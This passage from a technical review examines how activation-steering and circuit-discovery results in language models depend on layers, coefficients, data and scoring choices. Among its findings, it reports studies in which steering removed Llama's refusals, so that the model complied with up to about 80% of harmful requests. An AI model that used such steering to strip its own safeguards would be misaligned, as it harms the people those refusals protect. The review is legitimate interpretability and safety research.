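For each method, model and target, Siu and colleagues tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, where it applied, whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. They discarded settings that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much, then kept the setting with the best validation score. For explicit bias, measured by whether the model agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups, these were the winners:

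| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | layer 10, −2 | layer 8, −3 | layer 9, 2 |
| PCA | layer 8, 1 | layer 12, 1 | layer 15, −3 |
| LAT | layer 6, 1 | layer 8, 1 | layer 15, 2 |
| DIM | layer 14 | layer 16 | layer 9 |
| ACE | layer 8 | layer 18 | layer 11 |

No two methods have the same best layer in all three models. The best coefficients for CAA and PCA have opposite signs in every model, although both vectors point towards the examples with correct answers. (The sign of a LAT vector is arbitrary, because the random pairs ignore the labels.)

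Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Siu and colleagues published the best settings for factual questions both with and without the filter on changed predictions. In Gemma, the best CAA setting was layer 14 with a coefficient of −3 both times, but it scored 12.0% once and 12.5% the other time, a difference of one answer in 200. In Qwen, removing the filter moved the best CAA setting from layer 21 and a coefficient of 2 to layer 9 and a coefficient of −3, while the score fell from 14.0% to 13.5%. Removing a filter only adds candidates, so the best score could not have fallen if the measurements were exact. When many settings score almost the same, the layer of the best one is weak evidence of how much the layer matters.

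The differences for refusal are far too large to be noise. With the filter, Llama complied with 1.2% of harmful validation requests under LAT and 6.6% under PCA. Without the filter, it complied with 57.8% under LAT and 52.4% under PCA. Under DIM, it complied with 79.5% either way. A reader who saw only the filtered results would conclude that LAT cannot remove refusals in this model.

Many of the best results used a coefficient of −3 or 3, the limits of the search, so stronger steering might have worked better. All the vectors had length 1, while the typical activation in Llama-3.1-8B has a length roughly equal to its layer number. A coefficient of 3 is therefore about 38% of the activation's length at layer 8 but only 13% at layer 24, which puts deep layers at a disadvantage.

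### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu and colleagues also measured how each intervention changed behaviours outside its target. Weakening refusal changed social behaviours such as sycophancy by 12.9 percentage points (a root mean square over datasets, methods and models), almost entirely for the worse, but reasoning scores by only 0.9 points. Across all targets, 515 of 990 side effects were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero.

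The direction of a side effect can depend on the model and the method. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When the target was factual errors in Llama, PCA made the model more faithful to a given text and CAA made it less faithful. Dropping the filter often more than doubled the side effects. A low sensitivity index for the target behaviour is therefore not evidence that side effects are equally insensitive, so each one needs its own analysis.

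### Why effects rise, peak and collapse

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why more steering eventually stops helping. They analyse a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly, steered with a mean-difference vector. In that model, steering with coefficient $\alpha$ changes the probability of the next token $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

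$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token after contexts that show the concept, minus the same average after contexts that don't. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z')$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. But steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high $M$, so the average keeps rising. It eventually exceeds the $M$ of every token except those with the highest $M$, and each token it passes starts to lose probability.

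Suppose the concept is depression and only three tokens are possible: "the" with $M$ = 0, "sad" with $M$ = 2 and "despair" with $M$ = 3. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| Coefficient | "the" | "sad" | "despair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The combined probability of the two concept words keeps rising, but at a coefficient of 5 the model outputs little except "despair". A metric that counts only concept words would favour this setting.

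The peak also depends on the prompt, so prompt and coefficient interact even in this very simple model. "Sad" peaks at a coefficient of 1.73 here, but it would peak at 0.77 if a gloomier prompt gave the three tokens starting probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%.

Real transformers also rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so when the added vector is much longer than the original activation, almost nothing of the prompt remains afterward. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then stops depending on the prompt, which is why the damage levels off at extreme strengths.

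When the steering coefficient is small, the model's average prediction error rises with the square of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient cuts the increase to a quarter. They conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. In their theory this is almost true by definition, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error on its training data, so steering in any direction can't lower it.

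The theory assumes that every token and every context belongs to exactly one concept, but experiments on 11 models and 12 concepts mostly matched it: the probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, the prediction error was U-shaped around zero steering strength, and the share of replies showing the concept followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, that share dropped at some strengths because punctuation became the most likely next token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest coefficient that does not make the output degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a fixed limit on quality loss.

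### A narrow useful range

The useful range of steering strengths can be small. Researchers who tried to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. The model began to mention the tower reliably only when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation. Much weaker steering had no visible effect, and somewhat stronger steering produced strings such as "E E E E".

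A steering strength of half the activation's length was about twice the feature's highest activation in the training data. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet worked at ten times its highest activation, so a strength stated as a multiple of the feature's highest activation does not carry over between models.

No single strength worked for every prompt either. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" well, describing itself as a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. When asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11. A judge model rated replies from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and relevance. The combined score was 0.44 at the best coefficient, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model that was told to mention the tower.

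Another approach varies the strength with the input. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier at each layer to recognise activations from unwanted text, such as toxic sentences. Its output, between 0 and 1, scales the intervention separately for every token. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving performance. But it mainly prevents unneeded steering. A token the classifier confidently flags still gets nearly the full intervention, and someone has to choose the strength of that intervention.

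### Features that detect a concept without producing it

The texts that activate a sparse-autoencoder feature show what it detects, whereas steering requires a feature that changes what the model writes.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two properties separately for 100 random features at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They first converted each feature's direction directly into logits and listed the 20 tokens it would promote most if nothing later in the model altered it. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature strongly on the prompt "In my experience," and recorded how likely the top-ranked token from the list became.

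Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering it hard produced "school school school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Steering a hair feature at layer 22, with an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair when the strength was right. A study that selects features by what activates them may therefore find that steering fails in early layers, even though a different selection rule would have changed the result.

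On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from discarding features with low output scores. That figure compares their results in Gemma-2-9B with scores from the benchmark's own paper:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as reported with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
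| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, compared with unfiltered runs in the same study. Other differences in the steering method account for the rest.

The output-score filter may not help everywhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses a language-model agent to describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the paper reports that selecting features from these descriptions scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering in three models from another rule, which picks the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token.

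Filtering out features also narrows the claim, because AxBench pairs each concept with a feature. Discarding a feature also removes its concept, so the average covers only the remaining concepts.

Scores based on correlation can be misleading about the effects of steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected directions by a coefficient linking their activation to the outcome, then steered along each one with small positive and negative strengths. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. In four sets of comparisons, it had the wrong sign in 50%, 43%, 21% and 40% of cases.

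### Vectors that work backwards

A direction can detect a concept and still suppress it when added. Suppose a concept raises two internal signals, $a$ and $b$, by the same amount, and later layers compute $2b - a$. Whenever the concept is present, $a$ is high and the output rises, so $a$ is a perfect detector, but adding to $a$ alone lowers the output.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors in individual attention heads that detect a concept but steer the model away from it. They tested three models on five concepts, including corrigibility, refusal and truthfulness. For each model and concept, they steered the heads whose vectors best separated positive from negative examples, using more than 40 coefficients per head. They picked the three vectors with the strongest reversed effects on validation questions and measured them again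 on test questions, where many still had reversed effects. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a positive example above a negative one 97% of the time, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the coefficient rose.

In these cases the average effect reverses sign, whereas Tan and colleagues reported reversals on single inputs. These cases also show the limits of Braun and colleagues' finding that better-separated activations predict better steering. That finding is a correlation across datasets for vectors in the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out single heads that separate the examples well but steer in the wrong direction.

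Torop and colleagues deliberately searched for reversed vectors, so their count doesn't show how common such vectors are. Indirect evidence comes from their experiments with inference-time intervention, a method that steers many well-separating heads at once, all with the same sign. They checked whether steering each head moved later heads towards the concept or away from it, and flipped the sign for each head that moved later ones away. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, so reversed heads seem common enough to matter. The check correctly classified only 82% of the 90 vectors they had collected.

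A search that includes negative coefficients will correct a single reversed vector without anyone noticing. This may explain some of the negative values in the *SteeringSafety* results. The search cannot fix the signs when one coefficient controls many heads and only some of them need the opposite sign.

### From a few models to 36

Many steering methods were tested on only a few models when they were introduced. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, into one vector so that the model can do the task without the examples. Even after a search over every layer, the results varied widely, and several families showed no improvement or got worse.

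The third method, DoLa, compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually through the layers. Its original paper covered only the first Llama family. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for some of the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tried:

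| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Pythia's gain did not extend to a second factuality test, where its accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. In the models whose layers Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers does little to separate them. The original paper had also skipped a normalisation step. Correcting this reduced Llama 7B's score with DoLa on another TruthfulQA metric from 0.64 to 0.52. Its score without DoLa was 0.41.

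Results may not transfer even between models of the same family. In Siu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen 2.5, DIM had the worst ratio of effectiveness to side effects for bias in the 1.5-billion-parameter model (−2.75) and the second-best in the 7-billion-parameter model (6.88), though they call their ranking of methods stable across three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

### What the best setting hides

These studies try many settings and mostly report the best one. Choosing a setting and measuring it on the same data can greatly overstate its effect. Suppose steering does nothing, and the model answers 12% of questions correctly at all 54 settings in a grid of nine layers and six coefficients. On 200 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 54 scores would average about 17%, so a useless method would appear to add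 five points. In practice the bias is smaller because all settings are tested on the same questions, which makes their errors correlated.

Siu and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing settings on 10% of each steered dataset and measuring them on another 50%. Torop and colleagues also used separate data for choosing and measuring. Da Silva and colleagues chose DoLa's settings by the same TruthfulQA metric that they report. This favours DoLa, which makes its failure in most models more convincing.

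Even with fresh data, the result describes only the best setting, and the search for that setting can miss interactions between parameters. For DoLa, Da Silva and colleagues compared four groups of layers at one threshold, then six thresholds with the best group. Varying one parameter at a time covered nine of the 24 combinations.

The published results do allow a small sensitivity analysis of method and model. Siu and colleagues give the ratio of effectiveness to side effects for every method in every model. Treating the five methods and three models as equally likely, the variance of that ratio divides as follows:

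| Target | Method alone | Model alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Bias | 47% | 5% | 48% |

For hallucination, the choice of model matters most. For bias, the model has a first-order index of only 0.05 but a total index of 0.53, because LAT is the best method in Gemma and Qwen but the worst in Llama.

Each combination has only one measurement, so the interaction estimate includes noise, and ratios can vary widely when side effects are small. Every value also comes from a layer and coefficient tuned for that combination. Siu and colleagues' search must have produced validation scores for the whole grid. Applying the same calculation to those scores would show how layer and coefficient interact with method and model, without any new runs.

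## Stability studies of ablation and activation patching

Steering experiments usually produce a number, such as the change in a behaviour rate. Many ablation and patching experiments produce a circuit, a list of the components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. Both kinds of result can depend on the experimenter's choices. For example, a different sample of prompts might produce a different circuit, in which case the published circuit reflects the sample as well as the model.

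In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) treat circuit discovery as estimation. A circuit computed from a sample of prompts, like an average height computed from a sample of people, needs a measure of uncertainty. They reran one family of methods under many small changes and recorded how much the circuits varied.

### How an algorithm finds a circuit

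These methods represent the model as a graph in which each edge links one component's output to another component's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. The exact way to measure an edge's effect is to replace the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt and record how much the output changes. This is slow because it takes a separate run for every edge and prompt.

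Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each signal by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that signal. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over $K$ steps between the corrupted and the clean input:

$$s_e = \left(a_e^{K} - a_e^{0}\right)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_e^{k}$$

Here $a_e^0$ and $a_e^K$ are the signals on edge $e$ for the corrupted and the clean input, and $g_e^k$ is the gradient at step $k$. The algorithm combines each edge's scores over all prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values. Méloux and colleagues start with 30 edges and add more until a path connects the input to the output.

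The combined score does not show how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts divided by the size of its mean. It was about 0.5 for the exact effects and above 1 for the approximate ones. The variation in the exact effects comes from real differences between prompts, and the approximation adds more.

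Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. With 100 prompts and a coefficient of variation of 1, the standard error of the average is 10% of its value. But the algorithm then applies a cutoff, which can turn small errors into visible changes. If the 30th and 31st edges fall on either side of the cutoff and have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can swap them.

### Circuit overlap and faithfulness

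To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues use the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 12 have an overlap of 12/28, or 0.43. They need to share about 18 to reach 0.8.

A stable circuit can still be wrong, so they also measure faithfulness, how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. Their metric is circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

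The study tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one tuned to follow instructions, on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave something away, and it must name the other as the recipient. In Greater-Than, it must complete a year so that the result is later than a given year. In subject-verb agreement, it must pick a verb form that fits a noun.

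There were three ways of changing the data. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts from the original dataset with repetition until the new sample is as large as the old one. The second method generates whole new datasets from the same templates, and the third paraphrases the prompts. Nobody paraphrased the agreement prompts, so the published average for paraphrasing covers fewer cases than the other two. The last two columns correct for this by using only the five combinations of model and task that appear under all three changes:

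| Change to the data | Overlap, as published | Overlap, same five cases | Circuit error, same five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The gap between the first two rows is odd, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits had an error of 0.66 under bootstrap resampling and 0.65 on the original dataset, but only 0.15 on newly generated datasets. This suggests that the original and generated prompts must differ in some important way, perhaps in number or variety. The low overlap under bootstrap resampling is therefore a reason for caution about circuits from the original datasets, but it doesn't show that resampling disturbs a circuit more than paraphrasing does.

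Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an overlap of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Under bootstrap resampling, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets it, with an overlap of 1.00, and its circuit consists of a single edge. One edge can connect the input to the output only by skipping every attention head and MLP block, so this circuit explains little about how the model works. Greater stability also did not mean a better circuit when Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings instead of using a corrupted prompt. Overlap first fell as the noise grew, then rose again at high amplitudes, where the circuits performed badly.

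### Changing the method

In the same study, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the method. Starting from one baseline, they varied the scoring formula, the way of combining scores over prompts, and the replacement signal, one at a time. In the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, six of the seven resulting circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, so they were about equally faithful. Yet their overlap with the median circuit of the seven fell as low as 0.086. Given the published sizes of 10 and 28 edges, the two circuits with that overlap share only three edges.

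A low overlap, as measured by the Jaccard index, can come from a difference in circuit size rather than a disagreement about which edges belong. In the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, one method found 7 edges and another found 448, and the two circuits had an overlap of 0.016. Only 7 shared edges would give that value, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. It would help to report the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains, which is 100% here and 30% in the Greater-Than example.

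Méloux and colleagues also varied everything at once in GPT-2 small, including the data and the rule for selecting edges. Across 330 circuits, 464 edges appeared at least once. About half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and fewer than ten in more than 80%. This sampling is close to what a global sensitivity analysis needs, but the published results give how often each edge appeared, not how much of the variation each choice caused.

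Computing those shares would be fairly easy. Write each circuit as a row of 32,491 zeros and ones, one for each possible edge, and add up the variances of the columns. Jansen's formula for the total index then reduces to counting edges:

$$T_i=\frac{\text{mean number of edges that differ when only factor } i \text{ changes}}{\text{mean number of edges that differ when all factors are redrawn}}$$

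Suppose two circuits from independently drawn settings differ in 60 edges on average, and two circuits whose settings differ only in the replacement signal differ in 45. The total index of the replacement signal is then 45/60, or 0.75. This calculation is a proposal, and the existing 330 circuits may not include enough pairs that differ in a single setting.

### A score that depends less on the sample

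Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula, and a better formula reduces it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and the clean input the same weight, even if the signal on an edge barely moves in some steps and jumps in others. A simplified version of their counterexample has three steps:

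| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the signal | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The signal moves most where the output ignores it. Its true contribution is 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 1.67, by the average gradient, 0.67, and gets 1.11. If a second edge contributes exactly 1 at a steady rate, EAP-IG scores it correctly but ranks it below the first edge. The new score, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step, so it gets both edges right:

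$$s_e=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_e^{k}\cdot\left(a_e^{k+1}-a_e^{k}\right)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks contributions correctly if the contributions are additive. Later layers of a real transformer combine them nonlinearly, so the experiments matter more than the proof. For each task and template, the team drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

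### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues' second finding, that circuits vary with the prompt template, is harder to fix. They took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in many templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and almost no overlap between the groups. Circuits also varied by template on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

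They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited, and that steering through a task's circuit may fail on unfamiliar wordings. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. The circuits for thirty agreement templates fell into two main groups, so a handful of circuits might cover most wordings. The overlap between templates is also not always near zero. In small models trained on program code, circuits containing about 5% of all edges had an average overlap of 0.21 to 0.45 between templates, compared with about 0.03 for two random circuits of that size.

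Wu and colleagues moved a circuit from one prompt to another to show the danger for steering. The full model preferred the correct verb form by 0.120 in probability on "The teachers the parent". The difference was −0.224 when only the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" was active. They interpret this as a push in the wrong direction, which would be a sign reversal.

That interpretation also depends on the score of a circuit that did nothing, which Wu and colleagues don't report. It would probably be negative too, because every edge outside the circuit in this test carries the signal from a corrupted prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. Transfer in the opposite direction worked fairly well. The teachers circuit gave a preference of 0.257 on the senators prompt, compared with 0.353 for the full model, although the two circuits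 had an overlap of only 0.13. Low overlap is thus a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another prompt.

### How both results on rewording can hold

The overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing seems to contradict the finding that different templates produce nearly disjoint circuits. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this conflict. They cite Méloux and colleagues as finding that circuits change dramatically under paraphrasing, but paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap in that study.

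The main difference is probably that Méloux and colleagues find one circuit for a whole dataset, using scores combined over all its prompts, while Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts. If template A uses edges 1 to 10, template B uses edges 11 to 20, and every dataset contains equal numbers of both, then each dataset yields all 20 edges and the overlap between datasets is 1. The overlap between the circuits for a prompt from A and a prompt from B is 0. The dataset's circuit is a stable estimate, but no single prompt uses all of it. If a new dataset contained 95% A and 5% B, the edges for B might fall below the cutoff and disappear from the circuit.

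The studies also differ in how much they reword the prompts. The agreement templates include "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", which are not paraphrases of each other. In some templates the noun that determines the verb is the last word, while in others the model has to carry the information across several words, so it is unsurprising that different attention heads take part. Méloux and colleagues left this task out of their paraphrasing experiment, and Wu and colleagues show the clearest split on it.

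A direct test would be to find one circuit per template, using many prompts for each, and compare the circuits. If those circuits were also disjoint, template would be a factor with a large total index, and a circuit found on a dataset of mixed templates would support claims only about that mixture. Ablating such a circuit might have a good average effect but no effect on some templates.

### Variation across single inputs

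A circuit can be faithful on average and still look terrible on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign, because it comes from the way researchers define faithfulness. Let $Q$ be the amount by which the score changes when the input changes from corrupted to clean. Unfaithfulness compares this change in the circuit with the change in the full model:

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

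The ratio explodes when the full model's own change is close to zero, as in this invented example:

| | $Q_{\text{model}}$ | $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ | Absolute gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

The circuit is closer to the model on prompt 2, but its unfaithfulness there is twenty times as high. In the real data, prompts with a small $Q_{\text{model}}$ also tended to have high unfaithfulness but small absolute gaps. On one agreement template, most prompts had low unfaithfulness while one reached about 20, even though each prompt had its own circuit.

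Another cause is inside the model. When a prompt produces a stronger effect, the contributions of the most important edges grow more than those of the others, which Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of a weak effect than of a strong one.

They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. In the example this gives |1 − 0.45/0.51| = 0.12, whereas averaging the two ratios gives 2.1. The pooled value is less erratic, but errors on different prompts can cancel. If the model's change is 0.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, the pooled unfaithfulness is zero. Averaging the absolute gap between the two changes would avoid both problems.

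The argument doesn't apply to the sign reversals that Tan and colleagues found in steering. Their slope has no near-zero denominator, so a negative slope means that steering actually moved that answer in the wrong direction.

### Deletion and replacement

The result also depends on what replaces a component's output. If a component adds the same vector on every prompt, setting its output to zero may badly damage the model, but substituting its output from another prompt changes nothing. Substitution measures only how much the model depends on the part of the output that varies from prompt to prompt, while zeroing also removes the constant part.

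Guo and colleagues built a method on this difference, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. It extends the component indices that they adapted from Jansen's formula. For GPT-2 small, it works as follows:

1. Divide the model into 24 groups, the attention heads and the MLP block of each of its 12 layers.
2. Run each prompt and record $Y$, the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one.
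3. For each prompt, find the ten other prompts with the most similar $Y$ and similar direct contributions from each layer, and choose one of them as the donor.
4. Swap: at the last token, replace one group's output with its output on the donor prompt, let the later layers recompute, and record the new $Y$.
5. Zero: do the same with a vector of zeros.
6. Repeat this for 500 pairs of prompts, and compute two indices and their difference:

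$$T_{\text{swap}}=\frac{E[(Y-Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2V(Y)}\qquad T_{\text{zero}}=\frac{E[(Y-Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2V(Y)}\qquad \delta=T_{\text{swap}}-T_{\text{zero}}$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the wrong content does more damage than no content, and Guo and colleagues then call the group a content channel. If $\delta$ is negative, they call the group a substrate, which the computation needs regardless of the prompt.

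The matched donors are meant to keep the swapped activations close to those the model normally produces, but the matching made little difference. For the first MLP block on factual recall, the swap index was between 0.12 and 0.19 for all the matching rules Guo and colleagues tried, and 0.17 with random donors. They also discard any group with an index above 1, since a true Sobol index cannot exceed 1. This removed 3 of 72 groups over three tasks, and all 3 were in the first layer. In one example of continuing a repeated text, swapping the first MLP block moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th.

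### The component that other methods ranked low

The main result concerns factual recall. GPT-2 small ranked "Yahoo" first for the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", but "Yahoo" fell to 95th when the first MLP block's output was replaced with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Over all the pairs, this block had the highest swap index of the 24 groups, 0.181, and a $\delta$ of 0.103. Zero ablation ranked it 9th, direct logit attribution (which measures what a component adds directly to the logits) 11th, and a gradient-based method 13th.

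To find out what the first MLP block carries, Guo and colleagues chose donors that shared either the subject of the prompt or its relation, such as "is owned by". The block's swap index was 0.214 when the donor shared neither, 0.172 when it shared the subject, and 0.081 when it shared the relation. For the attention heads in layer 9 (counting from 0), sharing the subject mattered most, lowering the index from 0.067 to 0.014. They infer that the first MLP block carries the relation. A simpler explanation may be that swapping the block's output at the last token does little more than change the last word, here from "by" to "in", because only one layer of attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt by that point.

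Guo and colleagues attribute the difference in ranking to whether activations are replaced or deleted, but judging by their own numbers, the cause seems to be something else. On this task, the first MLP block ranks first under both replacement and deletion. Its zero index is 0.078, and no other group's can be above about 0.051, because the second-highest swap index is 0.044 and no group's zero index exceeds its swap index by more than 0.007.

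The 9th place apparently comes from scoring deletion by the average drop in $Y$ instead of the average squared change. Rises and falls cancel in an average drop, just as positive and negative effects cancel in Morris's $\mu$. If deleting a component raises $Y$ by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average drop is 0 and the average squared change is 4. The scoring rule changed along with the intervention, and the change in scoring seems to account for the gap between 1st and 9th place.

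A practical test gave mixed results. Guo and colleagues kept the highest-ranked groups and set all the others to zero at the last token. The intact model was right on 91.2% of prompts:

| Groups kept | Ranked by swap index | Ranked by average drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% |

The swap ranking has a clear advantage only with two groups. Even there, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of swapping from the effect of squaring.

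### Are these Sobol indices?

In 2021, researchers used Sobol indices to explain image classifiers. They masked regions of an image at random and calculated how much of the variance in a classifier's score involved each region. They drew the masks for different regions independently, as the theory requires. Researchers can't draw the outputs of a language model's components independently without creating combinations that don't occur in normal computation, because each layer takes its input from earlier ones.

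For example, suppose an early component contributes $a$ to the output, and a later one copies it and contributes $a$ again. If $a$ has a variance of 1 across prompts, the output $2a$ has a variance of 4. Swapping the early component also changes the copy, so the early component has an index of 1.00. Swapping only the later one gives an index of 0.25. If the two contributions were independent, as Sobol's theory assumes, each would have an index of 0.50.

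The same reasoning explains how an index can exceed 1. If the later component contributes $-0.6a$ instead, the output is $0.4a$, with a variance of 0.16. Swapping the later component then gives an index of 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, although each activation is normal by itself and only the combination is unusual. An index above 1 is therefore good evidence that the Sobol interpretation fails, but the values of 1.00 and 0.25 in the first example are also wrong, even though neither exceeds 1. Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the error that includes a term for dependence between components. They acknowledge that matching donors doesn't remove that term, and they checked the bound only on a small artificial model.

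The zero index departs further from the theory. Jansen's formula compares two independent draws, and zero is not a draw. Let a component's contribution to $Y$ have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ across prompts, and suppose the output responds linearly and the donor is random. The numerators of the indices are then:

| Replacement | Half the mean squared change |
|---|---|
| Output on another prompt | $s^2$ |
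| Zeros | $(s^2+m^2)/2$ |
| Average output | $s^2/2$ |

If $m$ is 0, the swap index is exactly twice the zero index. Simulations by Guo and colleagues agree, giving 1.035 for the swap index and 0.501 for the zero index. Most of the ratio of 2.31 for the first MLP block could therefore come from the formula, since a random draw is typically farther from another random draw than from the centre. The sign of $\delta$ still shows whether $s^2$ is larger than $m^2$.

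Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean ablation and again found a positive difference, which they take as confirmation. But this check was almost certain to pass, because in the linear case the swap index is always twice the mean-ablation index, so the difference is positive for every component whose contribution varies.

In these indices, the factors are the model's own activations and the variance is across prompts. An index of 0.181 for the first MLP block therefore describes how GPT-2 small computes its answers. Even a perfect version of the indices would not show how far the finding depends on the donor rule, the scoring rule or the task. A sensitivity analysis of the experiment would need the experimenter's choices as factors and $\delta$ or the ranking as the outcome.

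The first MLP block has a $\delta$ of 0.103 on factual recall but −0.122 on IOI, so whether it is labeled a "content channel" depends on the task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first layer's attention heads have the highest swap index on factual recall but a strongly negative $\delta$, while the first MLP block's $\delta$ is still positive.

### Small models and one-word answers

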